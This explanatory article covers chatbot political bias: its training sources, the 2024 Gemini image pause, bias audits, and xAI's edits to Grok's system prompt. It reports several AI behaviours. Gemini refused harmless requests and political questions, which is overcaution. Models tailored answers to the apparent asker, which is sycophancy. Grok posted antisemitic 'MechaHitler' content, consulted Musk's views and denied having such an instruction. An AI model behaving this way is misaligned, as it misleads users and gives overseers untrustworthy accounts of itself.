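# Political pressure and the disputes over "woke" and "anti-woke" chatbots

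## How chatbots acquire political leanings, and the Gemini image controversy of 2024

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answer questions in ordinary language using large language models (LLMs), which companies train on large amounts of text to produce text. Their answers to questions about subjects such as immigration, abortion, race or elections can lean to one side. Since 2024 users, company owners, politicians and government buyers, above all in the United States, have pressed AI companies to change how their chatbots handle these subjects. The chatbots have changed since then, but it is harder to establish whether the pressure was the cause, because answers also shift with every new model, often for reasons unrelated to politics.

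Critics call a chatbot "woke" when they think it favours progressive views on race, gender and diversity. "Anti-woke" describes chatbots, and rules for chatbots, whose backers want to counter that tendency. A political leaning is narrower and, unlike these labels, can be measured. It is the tendency of a model's answers towards the left or right on a particular test, and a different test may give a different result.

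### Four points of entry

A chatbot can acquire a political leaning from its training text, the examples used to fine-tune it, human ratings of its answers, or its system prompt.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the data behind three open models and used two other LLMs to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side. Of these, 1.66 to 2.55 times as many leaned left as leaned right, and the true skew may be larger, since the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. The researchers then had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice applications. Across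 eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the models' stances correlated with those in their training data, with a high average correlation of 0.88. However, each correlation is based on only eight points, and we can't conclude from it that changing the text would change the model. Only the developer can change this text, and only by training again, so outsiders have little influence over it. A legislature could require companies to document what the text contains, which Ceron and colleagues favour.

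Fine-tuning is further training that shapes how the model responds. In its simplest form, the developer supplies sample requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Olmo 3's developers publish their training data. Fewer than 3% of the example documents used in fine-tuning had a political slant, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, a much steeper ratio than in the pretraining text. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked the same model through its training stages and reports a bias proportion of 17.8% after pretraining and roughly double that after fine-tuning on examples. An owner who wants a different chatbot can commission different examples without starting over. A government buyer can also influence fine-tuning by writing requirements into a contract that the developer must then train the model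 to meet.

Human ratings enter through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to one request, and people say which they prefer. From these choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual formula turns scores into predicted choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

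If raters pick answer A over answer B about 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score A one point higher than B. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, so the chatbot comes to favor the kinds of answers that most raters prefer.

Who the raters are matters, but the evidence does not simply show progressive raters producing a progressive chatbot. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 American demographic groups. The models, which were not the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, best matched people from the South with less formal education and poorly matched people with more extreme ideologies. Which ratings a company keeps also matters. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority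 verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Companies steer raters with written guidelines and have faced pressure from users over them for years. OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) in response to people who had posted ChatGPT answers they considered politically biased. The company released part of its guidelines, including an instruction that raters not favour any political group, and promised clearer instructions on controversial figures and themes.

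The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's message. Changing it requires no training, so an owner who wants a quick result will try it first. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces edits that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made to the prompt of its "Ask Grok" function over a single week, and points out that users usually cannot see such changes. To test a method that detects slant, *Don't Change My View* (2025) needed only to rewrite Grok 4's published prompt by hand to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

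Researchers disagree about which stage matters most. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after the later stages of training, asking each which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Before that training, six of the seven were close to neutral. The training moved Western models away from China and most Chinese models towards it, so six of the seven families shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from neutral to odds of roughly 18 to 1 in China's favour, and no other model moved nearly so far towards China. With only seven families, the six-to-one pattern could be chance.

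This result may be consistent with that of Ceron and colleagues, who found the political direction already present after pretraining, though the two appear to conflict. Ceron and colleagues also found weak and inconsistent answers in untuned models, and Bladon and Bent concede that such a model might have a preference that their questions fail to bring out. Sympathy for a country also differs from a position on the left-right scale. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared 11 models on that scale and found the fine-tuned ones generally further left, though the measurements were unstable. A cautious reading is that the training text supplies a direction and the later stages make it stronger and more visible.

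Either way, people outside the company cannot change the chatbot themselves. Users complain, investors sell shares, and politicians criticise or threaten to legislate. These actions put pressure on the owner or the managers, who decide where to intervene.

### Three meanings of a neutral answer

Nearly everyone in these disputes asks for neutrality, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Suppose a user asks whether the United States should send troops to guard its border with Mexico. A chatbot could reply that it does not discuss political questions. It could give both sides, saying that supporters expect fewer illegal crossings while opponents object that soldiers have no training in police work. Or it could take a middle position and answer that a small deployment in a supporting role would be reasonable.

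Each of these has critics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model refuses without good reason or presents a political opinion as its own, and the second category would include the middle answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a moderate view is a political position like any other and that even silence helps whichever side is already stronger, so developers can only approximate neutrality.

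Presenting both sides is the best-supported approach, at least for satisfying people. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that both camps approve of at similar rates, and tests several kinds of answer on 20 issues. The balanced answer most often had the highest equal approval, with an average gap of under five percentage points between the camps. But people may like an answer that agrees with them even more, and may trust or use a balanced chatbot less.

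### Gemini's images of people, February to August 2024

On 1 February 2024, Google announced in *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* that its chatbot, then called Bard, could now generate images. The images came from a separate model, Imagen 2. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

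Around 20 February, users began posting Gemini's results on X. According to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), Gemini had produced a female pope, Black Founding Fathers and a dark-skinned soldier of Nazi Germany, and often failed to produce pictures of white people on request. Conservative commentators accused Google of anti-white bias. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Musk called both Gemini and OpenAI "woke" and "racist". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Google designs its image tools to reflect a global user base and would continue to do so for open-ended requests, but that historical subjects needed more tuning. On 22 February, Google paused all images of people.

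Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gave the official explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, a football player, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." The model had also become far more cautious than the company intended and refused some harmless requests. The historical pictures fit the first fault, and the refusals to draw white people look more like the second, though Raghavan did not say which fault caused which problem.

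By then the complaints had spread to Gemini's text answers. When one user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini answered that it was difficult to say. When Michigan Public reported on the exchange a few days later, Gemini was instead answering that Stalin was directly responsible for millions of deaths.

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.5% on 26 February, a loss of about $70 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"*. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* put the drop since the pause at 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, while the S&P 500 index lost 0.3%. Investors were therefore reacting to something specific to Alphabet, and Gemini was the obvious candidate. We cannot tell from share prices whether they feared a political backlash or had begun to doubt that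 Google was any good at AI. The loss came after the pause and so cannot explain the pause, though it may have sped up what followed.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then sent staff a memo on 27 February, which Albergotti (2024) printed in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and promised structural changes, updated product guidelines and more testing before launches. He did not say in the memo what the new guidelines would contain.

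Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in San Francisco, "We definitely messed up on the image generation," and blamed a lack of thorough testing, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'* (2024). He said Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and that nobody had intended it. He added that any text model, including Grok, would produce some answers that feel far left if people tested it deeply enough. He also said Gemini was already at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered.

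Google had first spoken of relaunching the feature within weeks, but it took six months. On 28 August 2024, the company announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only in English and for paying subscribers. The feature would not generate photorealistic images of identifiable individuals or any images of minors.

### What failed, and who had asked for it

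Raghavan did not explain what he meant by "tuning". It could mean fine-tuning a model or adding instructions that rewrite a user's request before it reaches the image model. Many people assumed the second, partly because OpenAI had already documented the practice. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in early test images tended to be white, young and female, so the company adjusted ChatGPT's system prompt to add more diverse descriptions when a request did not specify them. OpenAI acknowledged that such rewriting can alter what the user meant. Google's public explanations of the episode include no comparable document for Gemini. Albergotti judged that the fault lay in guardrails on top of the model, not in the model itself. That is plausible, and it would rule out the training text as the point of failure, but it is a reporter's interpretation.

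How the industry came to tune image generators this way is better documented than how Google's tuning worked. In July 2022, after early users flagged biased pictures, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that varied the people shown for a prompt such as "firefighter". Journalists continued to criticize image generators through 2023. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) cites a Bloomberg analysis of another generator, Stable Diffusion, which depicted chief executives as white men and rarely showed women as doctors or judges. The paper argues that such criticism led developers to add diversity measures, some of which backfired. Meta's image tool also drew complaints for depicting the Founding Fathers as racially diverse.

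Google was therefore under pressure from two sides. The tuning that conservatives attacked in February 2024 was a response to an older, accurate complaint, mostly about stereotypes. Under pressure from conservatives, Google then switched off the feature within about two days. The US government's July 2025 order against "woke AI" used images like these as an example. But the recorded changes are narrow: the feature was switched off, one answer about Stalin was replaced, and results improved on test cases that Google chose. These changes don't show that Gemini's wider values shifted. If Brin was right that the company did not know why its text model leaned left, it is unclear what Google could have adjusted.

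To credit a change in a chatbot to outside pressure, one would want to see four signs:

- The change follows the pressure. With Gemini the timing is about as clear as it gets.
- A mechanism is known. Everyone understands how a company switches a feature off. How Google retuned it afterwards is not public.
- Companies under less pressure did not change alike. When Baum and Villasenor tested OpenAI's DALL·E in March and April 2024, it was still turning "a group of rich people" into "a diverse group". That suggests Google's retreat was a response to its own troubles and not an industry trend, although Musk had attacked OpenAI too.
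- The change lasts. The pause ended after six months, and Google credited the returning feature to technical improvements, new evaluations and "clear product principles" without publishing the principles in its announcement.

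## What tests of political leaning have found

The complaints about Gemini were based on individual answers that users had chosen to post. To find out whether a chatbot has a general political leaning, researchers ask it many questions and score the answers by a fixed rule. Most early studies used forced-choice questionnaires, in which the model must pick one of the listed answers.

### From a statement to a score

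The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements. One is that it is foolish to be proud of your country, since nobody chooses where they are born. David Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, gave chatbots statements like this for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). He put each statement in a new conversation, after an instruction (one version begins "Give me a sense of your preferences"). The permitted answers followed, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a final line telling the model to choose one.

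Chatbots asked to choose from a test's listed answers often reply with a paragraph or say that they have no political views. Rozado used another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to assign each reply to a listed answer, and its classifications matched his own for 93% of a sample of 119 replies. When a reply fit none of the answers, his software asked again, up to ten times. GPT-4 gave no usable answer on about a third of tries, mostly because it refused.

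The chosen answer then becomes a number. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, use a simple rule for the Political Compass:

score for one statement = a × d

The score for each answer is a × d. The value of a is +2 for "strongly agree", +1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and −2 for "strongly disagree". The value of d is +1 if agreeing is the right-wing answer and −1 if it is the left-wing one. A model that agrees that national pride is foolish therefore scores 1 × (−1) = −1, one step to the left. The model's position is its average score over the whole test.

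The mix of statements affects that average. By Törnberg and Schimmel's count, agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of the 62 statements and the left-wing answer to 20. A model that agreed with everything would score (36 − 20) / 62, or about +0.26, without having any consistent politics. The six models they tested scored between −1.23 and −0.42, so this imbalance can't explain their left-wing scores and may make the models look less left-wing than they are.

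### Rozado's studies

Rozado first tested ChatGPT in December 2022, days after its launch. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he tentatively concluded that month that OpenAI was correcting a political leaning. In January he tested the chatbot again with 15 questionnaires, and it scored on the left in 14 of them. He published this result (Rozado, 2023) and withdrew his earlier conclusion because the December tests had used too little data.

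For the 2024 paper, published in *PLOS ONE*, Rozado gave 11 questionnaires to 24 chatbots, ten times each. Most of the chatbots, including an early version of Grok, scored left of centre. On the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to +10, they averaged −3.7 on economic questions and −4.2 on social ones. However, another questionnaire, the Nolan Test, classed most of the same chatbots as centrists, and Rozado could not explain the difference.

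Rozado also tested five base models, which had only been pretrained. They scored near the centre, but their answers were so often incoherent that the scores looked much like the ones he got by answering at random. He called the result inconclusive.

Shifting a chatbot's scores on political tests turned out to be easy. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 32,000 passages, some from conservative magazines and writers such as Thomas Sowell and some that he had generated. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, scored on the right. He used a similar amount of left-wing text to produce LeftWingGPT. Because he measured both models with the same questionnaires, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can change quiz answers, but not how much it changes the model's other writing.

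Later in 2024 Rozado tested models without giving them answers to choose from. For *The Politics of AI* (2024), a report for the British think tank Centre for Policy Studies, he asked 24 models for policy proposals and for descriptions of parties, leaders and ideologies, and had another model label the results. Twenty-three of the 24 leaned left in almost every category, and the exception was one its maker had designed to lean right. In his summary, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado reports that over 80% of the policy proposals were left-leaning. Other gaps were smaller, such as the one between descriptions of left-wing and right-wing national leaders, which averaged +0.48 and +0.36 on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

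A reader commenting on the summary objected that left-wing people tell governments what to do far more often than right-wing people, so asking for policy proposals already invites left-wing text. The objection is fair for the proposals, but it does not explain the descriptions of political parties, where left-wing parties averaged +0.71 and right-wing parties +0.15.

Rozado then combined four measures in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025): whether a model's wording resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which side its policy proposals favoured, how warmly it wrote about 290 public figures, and its scores on three questionnaires. To validate the wording measure, he applied it to a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of the outlets' slant. All 20 chatbots leaned left. Grok had the second-smallest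 lean, and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 had the largest. Because the ranking averages standardised scores, it shows which chatbots lean further than others, but not how far any chatbot is from neutral.

### Objections to the tests

One criticism of these tests is that few people ask a chatbot to choose from four listed answers. Rozado accepted this, and his later studies are the best reply to it, since the lean also appears when models write freely. He was less persuaded by critics who called the questionnaires unreliable because answers vary with the wording. In his 2024 data, a chatbot's score typically varied by only about 8% from one run to the next, so the tests are repeatable, though they could still measure the wrong thing.

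Free writing brings a new problem because it has to be graded, usually by another LLM. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had eight models act out 20 political scenarios, such as a dispute over a city's decision to shelter immigrants. A panel of three models, including Claude, which was also being tested, graded the results from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between +25 and +39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this is indistinguishable from zero. However, the graders also gave +15.5 to a control answer that the researchers had written to be balanced. Some of the measured lean may therefore come from the graders, and the same could be true of Rozado's later studies.

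The result can also depend on which questions the researcher picks. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and found the usual pattern: they agreed most with the left and least with the right. When he asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, most of them sided more often with parties of the centre and centre-right than with other parties. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate, which looks more like caution about change than ideology.

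Some of the apparent centrism, however, could come from the models' training data, which may have included the results of the referendums, held between 2021 and 2026. GPT-5.4 matched the public's verdict on 98% of the referendums, including 92% of the close ones, which is hard to attribute to political judgement.

Chatbots may adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2026 Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They changed only an opening sentence about the asker, and recorded which party's supporters each model's answers resembled more. With no opening sentence, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following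 question", the share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. An opening from a progressive Democrat raised it by less, to 85–93%.

Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. When they had to describe the asker, they nearly always guessed that it was a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the standard tests partly measure how models accommodate an imagined liberal researcher.

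Some of their results limit that conclusion. In a smaller experiment the asker posed as a student, an ordinary American or a retiree filling in a postal survey, and the answers moved less than a tenth as far as they did for the conservative Republican. If the left-leaning answers were mainly tailored to academics, the retiree should have received noticeably different ones. It seems more likely that the models give left-leaning answers to most people who do not mention their politics and different answers to conservatives who do. The models may also have treated the opening sentence as an instruction to write like a conservative, which Törnberg and Schimmel accept as part of the explanation.

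### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions from an earlier study by Stanford and Dartmouth researchers to six chatbots, limited the answers to 30 words and coded them by hand. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 presented only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on transgender rights that matched Musk's public position, but 40% of its answers presented only left-leaning arguments.

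The 30-word limit probably pushed every chatbot towards one-sidedness, because it left little room for two arguments, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Presenting both sides can also look odd, as when the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory and only Gemini offered an argument in favour.

The percentages are all consistent with a test of 30 questions, where one answer would change a score by more than three points. The three-point gap between Claude and Grok therefore means little, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to come from chance answers to one or two questions.

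### What changed under pressure

Around September 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, repeated an earlier test to see whether chatbots' political leanings had changed. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, they gave Rozado's prompts word for word to five mainstream chatbots and two conservative ones, asked every question three times, and kept the most frequent answer.

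Only Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, which matched a *New York Times* analysis. That result depended on the test, since a Pew Research Center quiz classed Grok as an "establishment liberal". The other mainstream chatbots that answered were still on the left. Brookings concluded that chatbots other than Grok had not changed significantly in response to the new politics in Washington.

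The test is too limited to support that conclusion, because a left–right scale does not record a change from answering to refusing. Gemini refused every question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. Gemini may have changed the most. In Rozado's ranking of January 2025, nearly a year after Google paused Gemini's images of people, the two Gemini models leaned furthest left. By June 2026, a newer Gemini was easily the most balanced chatbot in the *Post*'s test. The two tests are too different to show how far Gemini moved, and neither can show why. But if pressure has affected the mainstream chatbots, its effects may appear as refusals and two-sided answers, which a search for conservative opinions would miss.

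Arya's results look contradictory. In the Brookings test it was the most conservative chatbot. Pew's quiz put it in the rightmost category, "faith and flag conservative", and Arya rated Democrats at 20 out of 100 and Republicans at 70. Yet in the *Post*'s test it gave many more left-only answers than right-only ones. Gab may have altered the chatbot in the months between, but the difference in format is a likelier explanation. In a quiz the chatbot picks a label, and Rozado had already shown with RightWingGPT that fine-tuning easily changes such picks. The *Post* asked for an argument in the chatbot's own words, which can reflect more of its original training. Arya's conservatism was also inconsistent in the Brookings test, where its three answers to the same question differed 42.5% of the time and it sometimes garbled "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

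Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, gets its answers from the search company Perplexity. Its owners seem to have changed little except the sources. It cited the same handful of conservative outlets whatever the question, but still scored on the left in both quizzes.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in the autumn of 2025, a few months after the US order against "woke AI". The timing suggests a connection, since it was not clear how companies could comply with the order, as Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) points out. But OpenAI described its test as the result of months of work.

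OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. It penalised answers that presented political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side, dismissed or amplified the user's view, or refused without justification. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. This is an improvement of a few hundredths of a point, since the predecessors' worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

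OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. The *Post*, which tested a later model, found 80%, but the two figures would be compatible even if both had tested the same model, because OpenAI counted all of ChatGPT's answers, few of which concern politics, while the *Post* asked only contested questions. Wulfsohn (2026) left out this distinction when he reported the *Post*'s results for Fox News in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*.

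MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, disputed OpenAI's finding that bias arises mainly in response to emotional questions. It said it had received biased answers to neutral questions, such as which party was more responsible for that year's government shutdown. However, the group had demanded a one-word answer to that question, which leaves a chatbot little choice but to take a side or refuse.

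Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help, one from each political side, and checks whether the two answers are equally good. It covers 150 topics with 1,350 pairs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. Most of the models scored around 90% or higher, but Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and had trained the model not to sway users on important political questions. Anthropic was therefore prompting and training Claude to meet much the same standard that it was testing.

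Brookings objects that outsiders cannot tell how the two companies developed their tests, whether a company could game them, or whether anyone has audited them. This applies more to OpenAI, which gave no way to reproduce its work, than to Anthropic, which released its test as open source. Even so, Anthropic's main grader was Claude, which was also one of the models under test. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts as a check, and the two graders differed most over Llama 4, so Llama's low score depends partly on which model grades it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

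Four companies appear in both Anthropic's test and the *Post*'s, though with different models:

| Company | Left-only answers (*Washington Post*, June 2026) | Even-handedness (Anthropic, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 89% (GPT-5) |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

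The companies rank in the same order in both sets of results, although all four look nearly neutral only in Anthropic's. Anthropic measured whether a chatbot helps a progressive and a conservative equally well when each asks for help with their own side. The *Post* asked a plain question and recorded which side the chatbot took. A chatbot can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, and still argue against it when a user asks what the country should do.

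## Grok's marketing, its changes, and what users choose

Brookings found a clear shift to the right in only one mainstream chatbot, Grok. Its owner complains publicly about its politics, and xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, so outsiders can match many of the changes with earlier complaints.

### What xAI promised

xAI, which is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, launched Grok in November 2023 and promised that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. The company has since said that Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Musk has also promoted it as an anti-"woke" chatbot, as The Decoder noted in its report on the *Washington Post*'s test.

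These promises can conflict. A chatbot that refuses fewer questions may still give one-sided answers, and a company that sets out to counter "woke" answers has already chosen a political direction. Musk and many of his supporters have often found Grok too progressive, and in July 2025 he posted that he was "working on fixing" this.

### The prompt edits of 2025

In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee hired from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. According to Fortune (2025), he said that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. In May, according to xAI, another employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok repeated in public until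 xAI disabled it.

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it after a user on X complained that it was too progressive. Grok had said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could substantiate them. Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given its May prompt, but with the July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

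Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. On 11 July it told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. The Decoder links the antisemitic posts to the permission to be politically incorrect. If this is right, an instruction that followed a complaint about political violence also changed what Grok wrote about Hitler, which shows how imprecisely a system prompt controls a chatbot's answers.

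When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his favourite causes, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

Grok 4, released that July, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it first read Musk's posts on X. When asked about the New York mayoral election, it checked polls, then Musk's posts, and warned that one candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision". The news agency AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, found that Grok did this only for certain questions. Grok denied having any instruction to consult Musk. A chatbot's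 account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Grok may have consulted Musk's posts without being told to. A model that has information about who owns it might look up the owner's opinion when a user presses it for one.

### The New York Times analysis

The *New York Times* measured the effect of the prompt edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's interface for software developers. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. To recreate Grok as it was on a given date, the reporters supplied the system prompt xAI was using then. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, particularly on government and the economy, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

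At least 21 answers moved one way and about 14 the other, so the edits did not make Grok consistently conservative. Some individual answers changed much more sharply. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. Musk seems to have had more control over particular answers that annoyed him than over Grok's overall politics.

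The reporters' test swapped the prompts, so it shows the effect of the prompts but not of any retraining by xAI. They also tried the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't include these prompts, and it gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Much of Grok's slant on X in the summer of 2025 therefore came from a few lines of text that xAI could delete at any time.

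Grok's political behavior may have changed by 2026. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users revealed their politics in small talk before asking about abortion. Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that in October 2026, when researchers used the developer interface to make Grok 4.7 name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, it named the Republican in 92% of its answers. The cause could be new training or the web pages Grok found. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of its answers.

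### Customers or the owner?

The 2025 edits look more like an owner's preference than a response to the market. Users did complain, and one of them started the June dispute, but people who complain to Musk on X are unlikely to be representative of Grok's customers. No customer campaign preceded the answer about fertility. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. There is now little doubt that he drove the changes to answers he had publicly promised to change.

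Businesses could buy Grok without the edits, which is weaker evidence. It might mean that paying companies did not want a slanted chatbot, or only that developers expect to write their own prompts.

Usage figures do not settle the question either. In a February 2026 survey, 8% of American adults said they ever used Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*. In the same survey, 11% of men and 4% of women used Grok. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to use some chatbot, at 49% and 50%, so any political divide must be in which chatbot they choose.

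A SpaceX filing reported about 117 million monthly users of its "Grok AI features" in March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*. Politics may have little to do with this growth. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) described a report that sexual content accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic.

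The best evidence on the politics of Grok's users comes from X, where people can tag Grok or Perplexity's bot under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1.67 million such requests made in English between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

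Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so these Republicans were not choosing a bot that flattered their side. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew the source, but found no such divide for Perplexity. Grok's name seems to carry a political meaning regardless of what the bot writes.

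### What people say they want

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) measured perceived slant, the political direction that human readers see in an answer. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 18 assessments each, 180,126 in total, of answers by 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) explains that participants compared pairs of answers without seeing which models wrote them.

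Readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that when he and his colleagues looked at the major models released by late summer 2025, readers rated Grok the furthest left. A comparison covered by PsyPost found Grok 4's views close to those of other leading models. Republicans who prefer Grok may be responding to its reputation, to Musk, or to its integration into X.

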